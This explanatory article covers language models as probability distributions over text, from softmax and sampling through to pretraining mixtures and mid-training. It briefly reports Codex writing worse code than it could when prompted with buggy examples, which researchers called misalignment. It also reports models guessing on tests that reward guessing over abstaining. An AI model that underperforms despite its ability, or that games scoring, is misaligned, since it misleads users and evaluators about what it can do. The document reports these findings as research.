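# Language models as probability distributions over text: what training on human writing teaches, and how fine-tuning makes unwanted outputs less likely

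## What it means to say that a language model is a distribution over text

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers fit these parameters to trillions of words of mostly human writing. Given a question, the model computes how probable each possible next word is. A program then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply ends. The same question can therefore lead to many different replies. Some of them may be false or dangerous, and much of making a model safe to release is shifting the probabilities so that those replies come up less often.

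In the late 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon worked on predicting text. To study how much information written language carries, he had people guess a passage letter by letter and corrected each wrong guess. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM coined the term "language model" between 1975 and 1985 for models based on counts of how often words follow one another. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook that covers this history, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. *Sequence Modeling* (Mueller, 2026) defines it as a system that produces probabilities over whole sequences. The two definitions describe the same object because the chain rule of probability, explained below, converts next-word probabilities into sequence probabilities and back.

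### From a text to a next-token distribution

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Common English words tend to be single tokens, while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The fixed list of all tokens, called the vocabulary, typically has 50,000 to 100,000 entries (Krishnamurthy, 2026, *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*), though some vocabularies are larger. One entry is a special marker that ends the reply.

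For any text so far, the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the total, which makes them sum to one. With z₁, z₂ and so on for the logits:

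p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V)]

Jurafsky and Martin work an example with the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Their exponentials are 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, which add up to about 7.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the next-token distribution for that text, which is 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

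Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of any finite number is positive and only a logit of minus infinity would produce zero. Lowering one token's logit by 2.3 makes that token about ten times less likely relative to the others, and lowering it by 23 makes it about ten billion times less likely. Exact zeros can still occur in running systems, because a computer may round a tiny number down to zero or the sampling program may remove unlikely tokens before it draws. Giving every token some probability suits language. Smith (2017) observes in *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* that most sequences of words are not good sentences, "but almost anything is possible".

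### The chain rule and the probability of a path

A path is one complete sequence of tokens. The chain rule gives its probability as a product, in which the vertical bar means "given":

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The lecture notes *N-gram Language Models* (2026) illustrate the chain rule with "the cat sat", whose probability is that of "the", times that of "cat" after "the", times that of "sat" after "the cat". After "So long and thanks for", the next token is "all" with probability 0.44, and Jurafsky and Martin give "the" a probability of 0.77 once "all" has been added. The continuation "all the" therefore has probability 0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34.

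The rule is exact, so approximation comes only from how the model computes each factor. Older counting models looked back a few words at most, while current models can usually look back about 100,000 tokens, according to Krishnamurthy.

The resulting distribution is too large for anyone to write down. *N-gram Language Models* gives the number of possible ten-word sequences as about 10⁴⁷ for a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and at eighteen words the number exceeds the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Anyone who has the model can still compute the probability of a particular text by running the network on it and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But listing all the texts of a certain kind and adding up their probabilities is infeasible for most kinds.

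The possible continuations of a prompt (the text the model has to continue) form a tree. The prompt is the root, every possible next token is a branch, and a path runs from the root to an end marker. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, used this idea to build a writing tool with OpenAI's GPT-3 that let writers keep and extend several continuations. They found that the tree branches unevenly. In some places only one token makes sense, and the model often gives it more than 99 percent of the probability, while in others the probability is spread over several tokens that lead to quite different stories. A passage therefore contains fewer real choices than tokens.

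A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the reply gets longer. If each token in a 200-token reply has a probability of 0.5, the whole reply has a probability of 0.5²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the reply's probability is still only about 7 in ten billion. Such a reply can be ordinary, because the total probability of one is shared among an enormous number of possible replies.

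A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time behaves the same way. The single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, though in practice it never occurs. A particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less probable, but there are more than 10²⁸ such sequences, and together with the sequences that have close to 60 heads, they account for almost all outcomes. For the same reason, a low path probability alone does not mean that a reply is strange, and comparing the raw probabilities of a short reply and a long one mostly reflects their difference in length. Researchers usually compare the log probability per token instead.

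### Sampling and temperature

To generate a reply, a program computes the next-token distribution, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats until it picks the end marker. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. It gives the same output for the same input, and Jurafsky and Martin report that the text is generic and often repetitive. This may be because a sequence made up entirely of most-probable choices is itself untypical, as in the coin example. The usual alternative, sampling, picks each token at random with the probability that the model assigns to it, so a token with probability 0.08 comes up about 8 times in 100.

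Thousands of tokens in the vocabulary would be odd in any given place. Each is very unlikely, but Jurafsky and Martin point out that together they are likely enough for plain sampling to produce weird sentences. If 10,000 unsuitable tokens each have a probability of one in a million, there is a 1 percent chance of choosing one at each step, and a 100-token reply has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one.

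Temperature is the common remedy. The program divides every logit by a number τ, the temperature, before it applies softmax:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / [exp(z₁/τ) + … + exp(z_V/τ)]

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits and shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, while a temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At τ = 0.5, the logits from the earlier example double to 2.4, 1.8, 0.2 and −1, and the probability of "all" is 11.02 / 18.66 = 0.59.

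| Temperature | "all" | "the" | "your" | "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.000016 | 0.00000004 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Jurafsky and Martin's version of this table shows 0 for the last two words at temperature 0.1 because they rounded the values. The unrounded values above are small but positive.

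### The probability of a token, of a path and of a behaviour

Developers who want a model to stop doing something rarely have one exact text in mind. They care about a behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions, and a behaviour can take countless wordings. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that show it:

P(behaviour | prompt) = sum of P(path | prompt) over every path that shows the behaviour

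For example, a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species* may well give the token "Charles" a high probability. Jurafsky and Martin note that "The" is another likely first token, presumably for a reply like "The author was Charles Darwin". The probability of a correct answer includes both of these openings and many other wordings, so it can be far higher than the probability of "Charles" and is certainly higher than that of any single wording.

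Some prompts ask for something the model should refuse. In one training example that Jurafsky and Martin adapt, a parent asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with a daughter who is home alone. The good reply opens with "Sorry" and the bad one with "Sure". The table below gives invented probabilities for a model with three possible first tokens after such a prompt. The third column gives the chance that the rest of the reply is bad, given that first token.

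| First token | Probability of the token | Chance of a bad continuation | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 |
| "Sorry" | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| "Well" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.093 |

The bad behaviour has a probability of 0.093. No single token or path in the tree has that probability, since each "bad continuation" covers many different texts. The first tokens also rank differently by probability than by how much they contribute to the risk. "Well" is the rarest opening, but it leads to almost a third of all bad replies because what follows it is so often bad. "Sure" is followed by a harmless reply nine times in ten, but it contributes the most because it is so common. Even "Sorry" carries some risk, since a reply can begin with an apology and then comply.

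Nobody can add up every path in a real model, so evaluators estimate the sum. They sample many replies, have people or another model judge which ones are bad, and count those. In 1,000 samples from this tree, they should find about 93 bad replies, give or take nine. The estimate depends on how the judges define "bad", which the distribution does not determine.

The probability of a bad output also depends on the sampling settings. A temperature of 0.5 divides the logits by 0.5, which is the same as squaring each probability and rescaling. The first tokens then go from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If each continuation is a single choice between one bad token and one harmless token, the bad total drops from 9.3 percent to 1.3 percent. At a temperature of 2 it rises to 22.5 percent, though the model's parameters haven't changed. The probability also depends on the prompt, including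 the system prompt, which is text from the developer or operator that the program places before the user's words without showing it to the user. A behaviour's overall rate is an average over prompts, so it depends on which prompts users send.

The same description applies to systems that do more than chat. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Those tokens are part of the sequence, so the probability of a given answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that could lead to it. According to Jurafsky and Martin, an agent (a model that can call other programs) also writes its actions, such as web searches, as part of its output. The results are added to the context for the next token, although the model did not generate them.

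### Measuring fit and distance

Training needs a number for how badly the model predicted a text. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss. For a single position in a training text it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

With natural logarithms, the loss is −ln 0.44 = 0.82 if the next word was "all", and −ln 0.08 = 2.53 if it was "that". A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training averages the loss over many positions and adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower that average. At each position the network receives the true preceding text, even where it would have predicted different words.

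Logarithms turn products into sums, so the losses along a text add up to the negative logarithm of its path probability. For "all the", the losses are 0.82 and 0.26, which add up to 1.08, and exp(−1.08) is again 0.34. Lowering the total loss on a corpus, the body of text used for training, is therefore the same as raising the probability the model assigns to that corpus.

A second quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same tokens:

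KL(P, Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × log [P(token) / Q(token)]

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the first tokens of the example tree have probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 under P, and further training changes these to 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, which is Q. Then KL(P, Q) = 0.60 × ln 3 + 0.30 × ln(3/7) + 0.10 × ln 1 = 0.659 − 0.254 + 0 = 0.405, while KL(Q, P) = 0.373. Because the order changes the value, anyone who reports KL divergence has to state it. The divergence is infinite if Q gives zero probability to a token that P allows, but softmax rules this out.

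Krishnamurthy shows that when the target is a single known token, the KL divergence from target to prediction reduces to the negative logarithm above. When the target is spread over several tokens, some loss is unavoidable. If human writers continued a text with "Sure" 60% of the time, "Sorry" 30% and "Well" 10%, a model that matched them perfectly would still have an average loss of 0.898. A model that assigned them 20%, 70% and 10% would have an average loss of 1.303, and the difference of 0.405 is exactly the KL divergence. A model therefore has the lowest loss when it reproduces the writers' proportions, including how often they write "Sure".

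### The stages of training

Developers now usually train a model in four stages, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Pretraining fits the model to an enormous corpus, mostly from the web, and produces a base model. Fine-tuning then continues training on much smaller, more targeted data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same cross-entropy loss to example replies. Preference training uses preference pairs, which are two replies to the same prompt, one marked as better by a person or another model, and shifts probability from the worse reply to the better one. Finally, reinforcement learning raises the probability of replies that earn a high numerical score, called a reward, for instance because they answer a mathematics problem correctly.

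Whether a fine-tuned model is still a "next-word predictor" is partly a dispute about words. Jurafsky and Martin describe answering a question and following an instruction as "all just predicting tokens". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objects that after reinforcement learning a model no longer simply predicts the most likely next word. Jurafsky and Martin are right about the form of the output, because at every stage the network produces logits, softmax turns them into a distribution, and the chain rule applies. CSET's objection is about what the probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 0.60 for "Sure" estimates how often "Sure" would come next in text like the corpus. After fine-tuning on preferences or rewards, it is only the rate at which the model produces "Sure" at temperature 1, and it need not match how often any group of writers would use the word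 there.

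## What a model learns by predicting human writing

Pretraining pulls a base model towards the distribution that produced its corpus, because any mismatch with that distribution adds to the cross-entropy loss. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, use the term "ideal estimator" for a model that matches the distribution exactly. Real models only approximate it, because corpora are finite and networks are imperfect.

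No single author wrote the corpus. Experts and beginners contributed to it, and so did people who wanted to inform, to persuade, to amuse or to deceive. The distribution that training approximates is therefore a mixture:

P(text) = sum over kinds of writer of P(writer) × P(text | writer)

Here P(writer) is the share of the corpus that comes from that kind of writer. The loss is calculated the same way for every writer, so if 10 percent of writers give a wrong answer in some context, the model with the lowest loss gives that answer a probability of 10 percent.

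### Earlier text as evidence about the writer

Suppose a corpus consists of program files, and one person wrote each file. Careful coders wrote 70 percent of the files, and 5 percent of their functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) contain a bug. Careless coders wrote the other 30 percent, and 40 percent of their functions contain one. Before seeing any code, the chance of a bug in a function is

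0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.035 + 0.120 = 0.155

or 15.5 percent, although no coder in this corpus errs at that rate.

Now suppose that the first function in a file has a bug. Careless coders account for 0.120 of the 0.155, so the probability that one of them wrote this file rises from 30 percent to 0.120 / 0.155 = 77.4 percent. The chance of a bug in the second function becomes

0.226 × 0.05 + 0.774 × 0.40 = 0.321

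or 32.1 percent. That is more than double the starting value, although the first bug did nothing to cause the second. (The calculation assumes that each coder's bugs occur independently of one another.)

| Functions so far | Probability that the coder is careless | Probability of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 15.5% |
| One clean | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Ten clean | 0.4% | 5.2% |
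| One buggy | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Two buggy | 96.5% | 38.8% |

Each bug multiplies the odds that the coder is careless by 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, while each clean function multiplies them by 0.60 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63. Between four and five clean functions offset one bug. A long prompt can supply enough consistent evidence to bring the predicted error rate close to that of one kind of coder.

Training favours models that use context in this way. A model that predicted a bug with 15.5 percent probability everywhere would have an average loss of 0.431 on the second function of a file, compared with 0.415 for a model that took the first function into account. This difference affects training even if nobody labels the coders as careful or careless.

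### Buggy code in the prompt

OpenAI tested this prediction on Codex, a GPT model it had fine-tuned on public code from GitHub. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), its researchers expected Codex to continue confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, even when it could write better code. They used 158 short programming problems with automatic tests and wrote subtly buggy solutions to 30 of them. Some prompts had three solved examples, either all correct or all subtly buggy, followed by a different problem. Others had only the problem.

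Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained good ones, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. The researchers called this misalignment rather than incompetence, because the same model could write better code.

If larger models are better at picking up evidence about the writer, that would explain the growing gap. But the buggy examples might have made the model perform worse just because they were unusual. The researchers thought this unlikely to matter much, since GitHub is full of poor code and they had chosen common mistakes, such as counts that are off by one. Codex may also have copied local patterns from the examples without inferring anything broader about who wrote them. The experiment is five years old, so it provides little evidence of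 how strong the effect is in current models.

Newer studies have mostly measured something slightly different. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) put the suspicious code inside the function that the model had to finish. On one set of problems, the share that models solved at the first attempt fell from 41.1–54.9 percent to 0.5–3.1 percent. They did better, at 3.9–9.3 percent, when they received no partial code. Much of the drop may come from the difficulty of working around an existing flaw. The researchers read one model's failed attempts and found that it had often completed the code as usual, without adjusting for the bug. This is compatible with faithful prediction, since a human coder who hadn't noticed the mistake would also carry on as usual, but it isn't evidence that the model had inferred a careless writer.

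*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on completing code from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs. In places where programmers had made mistakes, the models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code. They may have learned the mistakes from similar code, or these places may be hard for both people and models.

A model's output also reflects its training data less directly than the coder example suggests. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) compared what code models wrote with what their training data contained. The models had encountered more fixes than bugs overall, yet they generated the buggy versions at substantially higher rates, especially where the training data held only the buggy version. However, the fixed code scored higher on one measure of probability, since its least likely token tended to be more probable than the buggy code's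 least likely token. Both results can be true because a single token does not determine the probability of a whole text, and the decoding method also affects what a model writes.

The Codex experiment remains the most direct of these tests of the mixture account. Its bugs were in separate, finished functions, so the model did not have to repair or work around them.

### Base models as simulators of writers

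A writer known as Janus, who spent hundreds of hours experimenting with the base model GPT-3, developed this idea into a general view of base models as simulators. In this view, a base model given the start of a document generates possible continuations, and anyone who appears to speak in the text is a character in the simulation. Murray Shanahan and co-authors have similarly described language models as role-playing.

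The pretraining loss rewards only a match with the corpus, but a model may be too weak to achieve that match. It can simulate a writer only as well as it can use the evidence in the text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", this model cannot use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because the word is too far back. If half the prompts start with "She" and half with "He", the model will be wrong at least half the time.

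The claim that a good predictor simulates people assumes that it must represent the writers behind the text. The coder example shows why inferring the writer would help. However, any system that gives 15.5, 12.5 and 32.1 percent in the right places has the same loss, whether it represents carelessness or only contains a very large collection of word patterns, so we can't tell which from its outputs alone. Some documents, such as chatroom logs, also have no single writer, and others, such as tables of stock prices, record a process. Janus allows for this by counting groups of people and impersonal processes among the things a base model can simulate.

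Janus also holds that the prompt selects what the model simulates, and practical evidence supports this. GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers better when the prompt looked like a programming tutorial demonstrating Python's sorting function. But a prompt rarely narrows the possibilities to one. Reynolds and McDonell distinguish uncertainty about what happens next from uncertainty about what is already true but unstated, such as whether a mysterious mentor in a story is good or evil. In the coder example, the unstated fact is whether the coder is careless.

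A human coder is careful or careless before typing anything, but a model imitating human coders does not have to settle this in advance. It writes a bug into the first function with a probability of 15.5 percent, and that bug, now part of the context, raises the chance of another to 32.1 percent. Across many files, the result is the same as if the model had picked a coder to imitate at the start, and two bugs in a row have a probability of 0.155 × 0.321 ≈ 0.05 either way. Within a single file, though, a bug that occurs by chance early on makes the rest of the code worse.

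Janus concludes from these premises that the goals and beliefs in a text belong to the simulated character and not to the model, since a system that predicts agents need not be an agent. This is reasonable for base models to the extent that they predict the corpus closely. It is weaker for chat assistants, because reward training pushes them towards one stable character and away from estimating what other writers would say. The distinction also has limited value for safety, because a fraudulent email does the same damage whether the model had the goal of defrauding someone or only continued a document that a fraudster might have written.

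### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

A model that predicts text faithfully will generate some false statements even if every sentence in its training corpus is true. Researchers call these plausible false statements hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that generates whole sentences of this sort will nearly always produce false ones.

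Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication of *The Shining* in 1977 as an example. By contrast, a model can learn the rules of arithmetic and apply them to numbers that never appeared in the corpus.

Suppose a corpus contains ten birthday statements. Four are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and three obscure people have one each. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the probability that the next birthday statement will be new as the share of statements that have appeared exactly once, which here is 3 in 10. A model that matches the source of the corpus should therefore give about 30 percent of its probability for birthday statements to ones that are not in the corpus. Each new person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and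 the model has no basis for choosing among them, so almost all of that 30 percent goes to false statements.

This step depends on calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she predicts a 30 percent chance. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak version of this for language models. They take all the texts that the model gives more than a certain probability, add up the model's probabilities for them, and compare the total with those texts' true share.

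Cross-entropy training moves the total probability the model gives these texts toward their true share. If the model gives them a total of 0.8 and their true share is 0.7, scaling all their probabilities down by the same factor to total 0.7, and scaling the rest up to total 0.3, would lower the average loss by 0.028. A model that can make this adjustment has therefore not yet minimized its loss. There is some evidence that pretraining has this effect in practice. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 showed good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning, although such questions are a narrower test than free writing.

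The 2025 version of the proof includes prompts and allows the answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent,

false-statement rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question comes up with an answer exactly once, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ is the gap in calibration. For birthdays E is 364. With a billion examples, a share s of 20 percent and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.200 − 0.0055 − 0.0050 = 0.189. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated method whose error rate would be at most about 20 percent in this case, so the bound leaves little room for improvement.

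A cleaner corpus would not remove the problem. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) stress that the result holds even if the corpus has no errors and many admissions of ignorance. Errors in the corpus would only raise the rate. They contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong because they come up so often.

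The proof covers only some of the false statements that models make. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a published article usually appears in many places, so their bound doesn't explain why models invent references, as early chat assistants often did. Models may also make false statements because they lack the capacity to store everything in the corpus, or because they repeat common misconceptions from it.

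A model can avoid false statements by giving up calibration, so the proof does not make them inevitable. For rarely stated facts, then, making a base model more truthful means making it predict text less faithfully. A program that gives stored, correct answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else makes no false statements, but it predicts human writing very badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that language models can also decline to answer when they are uncertain. In an experiment reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), researchers deliberately moved probability onto facts that a model had learned well, which made the model less calibrated and reduced its false statements.

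### Probable text and correct answers

Accuracy can also depend on how common the text of the correct answer is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this from the way models learn (autoregression means producing text one token at a time, each based on the ones before). In one test, language models had to decode simple ciphers, which replace letters with other letters. Their accuracy varied substantially with the probability of the text involved, even though the decoding rule is the same for ordinary and odd messages.

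Suppose, for example, that a model's processing of a cipher favours the correct message over a more ordinary one by 9 to 1, but that the ordinary message is 20 times as common in human writing. A predictor that combines the two would favour the ordinary message by 20 to 9, giving the wrong answer a probability of 69 percent. If the cipher had favoured the correct message by 1,000 to 1, that message's probability would have been 98 percent. The effect should therefore matter most on tasks that are difficult for a model, so *Embers of Autoregression* looks for it on tasks where models still make a fair number of errors.

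Writing out intermediate steps can make a difficult task easier. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues attribute the original failure mainly to the model receiving text as tokens rather than individual letters, so the example does not directly test the effect of probability. But it suggests that a model that breaks a task into easy steps has less need to rely on what is common.

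A person who asks a question usually wants the right answer, not a typical piece of text. Wagner and Abend separate three aims that researchers often confuse: matching what people write, matching how often events happen in the world, and giving the best single response. In their example, a biased coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but people who write about coins mention heads 75 percent of the time.

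| Aim | Probability of answering "heads" | Chance of predicting a toss correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Match what people write | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Match the coin | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Give the best single prediction | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The most accurate policy is to answer "heads" every time, although the coin sometimes lands tails and the writers sometimes answer "tails". Where writers make different mistakes, always giving their most common answer can be more accurate than most of the writers are. Text can also give a misleading picture of the world even when every writer is correct. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow.

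Training for correct answers can encourage guessing, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. They propose stating in each question how the test scores errors and abstentions. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a guess is worthwhile only when it has more than a 75 percent chance of being right.

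## Training on expert writing

Developers can change the mixture that a base model learns. They can repeat textbooks, proofs and well-written code, discard weak web pages, or have another model write more text in the style they want. Each of these raises the weight of expert writing in the corpus. If w is that weight, the training distribution q is

q = (1 − w) × web + w × expert

where "web" and "expert" stand for the distributions of the two kinds of text. Take a feature such as checking the answer at the end of a worked solution, and suppose that it appears in 2 percent of web solutions and 60 percent of expert ones. At w = 0.01, its overall rate is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.026, or 2.6 percent. At w = 0.20, it is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.136, or 13.6 percent. Extra expert text also dilutes whatever is rare in expert writing, including harmful text, but removes none of it.

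Those rates apply when the context doesn't indicate who is writing. When the context makes clear that the writer is an expert, the rate should be 60 percent at either weight, because adding more expert documents does not change what is in them. Many prompts fall between these cases. Wording that is 20 times as common in expert text as in web text multiplies the odds that the writer is an expert by 20, just as each bug multiplied the odds of a careless coder by 8.

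| How much more common the context is in expert text | Rate at w = 0.01 | Rate at w = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 2.6% | 13.6% |
| 20 times | 11.7% | 50.3% |
| 1,000 times | 54.8% | 59.8% |

In this example, extra weight makes the most difference to a prompt with slight signs of expertise and little difference to one that already reads like a textbook.

### How much expert text a model needs

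The 60 percent figure holds only if the model has learned the expert patterns. A network has limited capacity, so it may never learn patterns that rarely help its predictions. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They wrote biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They then trained models on the mixture and tested how many of the facts the models could complete.

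A model with 70 million parameters, trained on a mix that included 320,000 biographies, recalled almost none of them when they made up 10 to 25 percent of the mix. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when their share exceeded 30 percent. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies had near-zero accuracy at shares up to 30 percent, but reached 80 percent accuracy when the share was 40 percent. Longer training barely helped. With biographies at 20 percent of the mix, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them.

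Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. Training tends to use the network's limited capacity for whatever reduces the average loss most, and learning a fact that appears half as often reduces it half as much. Every biography was equally common, so they all stopped being worth storing at about the same weight, which explains why the change is so sudden. Real expert writing contains both common and rare patterns, so a model with too little capacity would probably miss the rare ones first.

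Gu and colleagues also found a similar threshold for a small skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points. Larger models need a lower weight, but expert sources can be a tiny part of a real corpus. The researchers note that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1 percent of the tokens for the open model OLMo 2. They found that a model can learn more at the same weight if the expert data is cut to a random subset, so that each remaining fact comes up more often, or if compact restatements of the facts are added.

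The weight given to expert text in training affects both what a model does by default and how well it learns expert patterns.

### From synthetic textbooks to mid-training

In an early demonstration at Microsoft, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built phi-1, a coding model with 1.3 billion parameters. Its pretraining corpus had about 6 billion tokens of public code, filtered for educational value, and under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks written by the language model GPT-3.5. phi-1 solved 50.6 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, compared with 47 percent for GPT-3.5.

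The textbooks account for only a small part of this result. In a version with 350 million parameters, filtering the code raised the score from 12.2 to 17.7 percent, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1 percent. The full-size model scored 29 percent after pretraining. It passed 50 percent only after fine-tuning on 180 million tokens of short exercises in writing functions like those in the test.

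Many developers now concentrate expert writing in a separate stage called mid-training, late in pretraining and before fine-tuning. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but more of the corpus is mathematics, code, science and worked answers, usually with some general web text kept in. The survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes one recipe that raises mathematics and code to about 70 percent of the data.

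*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the procedure for a family of open models. Pretraining used 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-training another 100 billion, less than 2 percent of the total. The mid-training mix was about 27 percent selected web pages, 20 percent code, 19 percent mathematics and 14 percent questions and answers. The rest was written-out reasoning, instructions with replies, and scientific papers. More than half of the mix was synthetic, much of it web pages rewritten by language models or problems solved by them. Much of the training text at this stage therefore imitates expert writing.

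To test a source with little compute, the developers usually trained the model on 5 billion tokens from it and 5 billion tokens of web text. Training on one source, mathematical web pages that another model had rewritten, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, by 27.4 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra training itself, because the comparison is with the model before this training.

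The developers also ran the full 100-billion-token stage with two lopsided mixes, and the scores show what each one cost:

| Mid-training mix | Mathematics | Code | Questions with written answers | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| No question-answer or instruction text | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 | 77.4 |

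The mixture formula doesn't require this trade-off. A geometry problem and a history question are different contexts, so an ideal estimator could match the experts in both. The losses presumably come from limited network capacity and too few training steps.

The order of the text also matters, because later training steps partly overwrite earlier ones. Suppose expert text has a weight of 1 percent in pretraining and 50 percent in a late stage as short as Olmo 3's. Its weight over the whole of training is only 1.8 percent. A model that matched all its training text equally would check its answers 3.1 percent of the time, while a model that matched only the late stage would do so 31 percent of the time. A real model should fall between these figures, which would explain how a short late stage can shift a model's defaults so much.

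*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) compared training schedules on models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 128 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on a narrow task. For the largest model, mixing 20 percent code into the web text lowered the final loss on Python code from 2.174 to 1.888, which means the model gave the correct next token about a third more probability on geometric average. The code made almost no difference to the loss on general instructions and slightly raised it on science questions.

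Liu and colleagues also tried switching entirely to code late in training. A model with 160 million parameters trained this way had a loss of 2.219 on Python code, compared with 2.134 for the 20 percent mix and 2.314 for web text alone. The switch did worse than the mix even though it used about twice as much code, and it made the model worse at predicting web text. But the mix started after 12.6 billion tokens and the switch after 83 billion, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of mixing from the benefit of starting early.

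Their other tests suggest that timing matters. A mix with 80 percent code worked best when it started early, but when it started after 105 billion tokens, it did worse than a mix with 10 percent. The advantage of starting early may not carry over to larger models, because those tests used only the two smallest models and the Olmo 3 developers saw large gains from a very late start.

Mid-training can also look much like fine-tuning. *Closing the Loop* (2026) trained a model on 100 billion tokens of instructions and responses, counting the loss only on the responses. The model's GSM8K score rose from 35.3 to 83.3 percent, though the two tests used different prompt formats, which may explain part of the increase.

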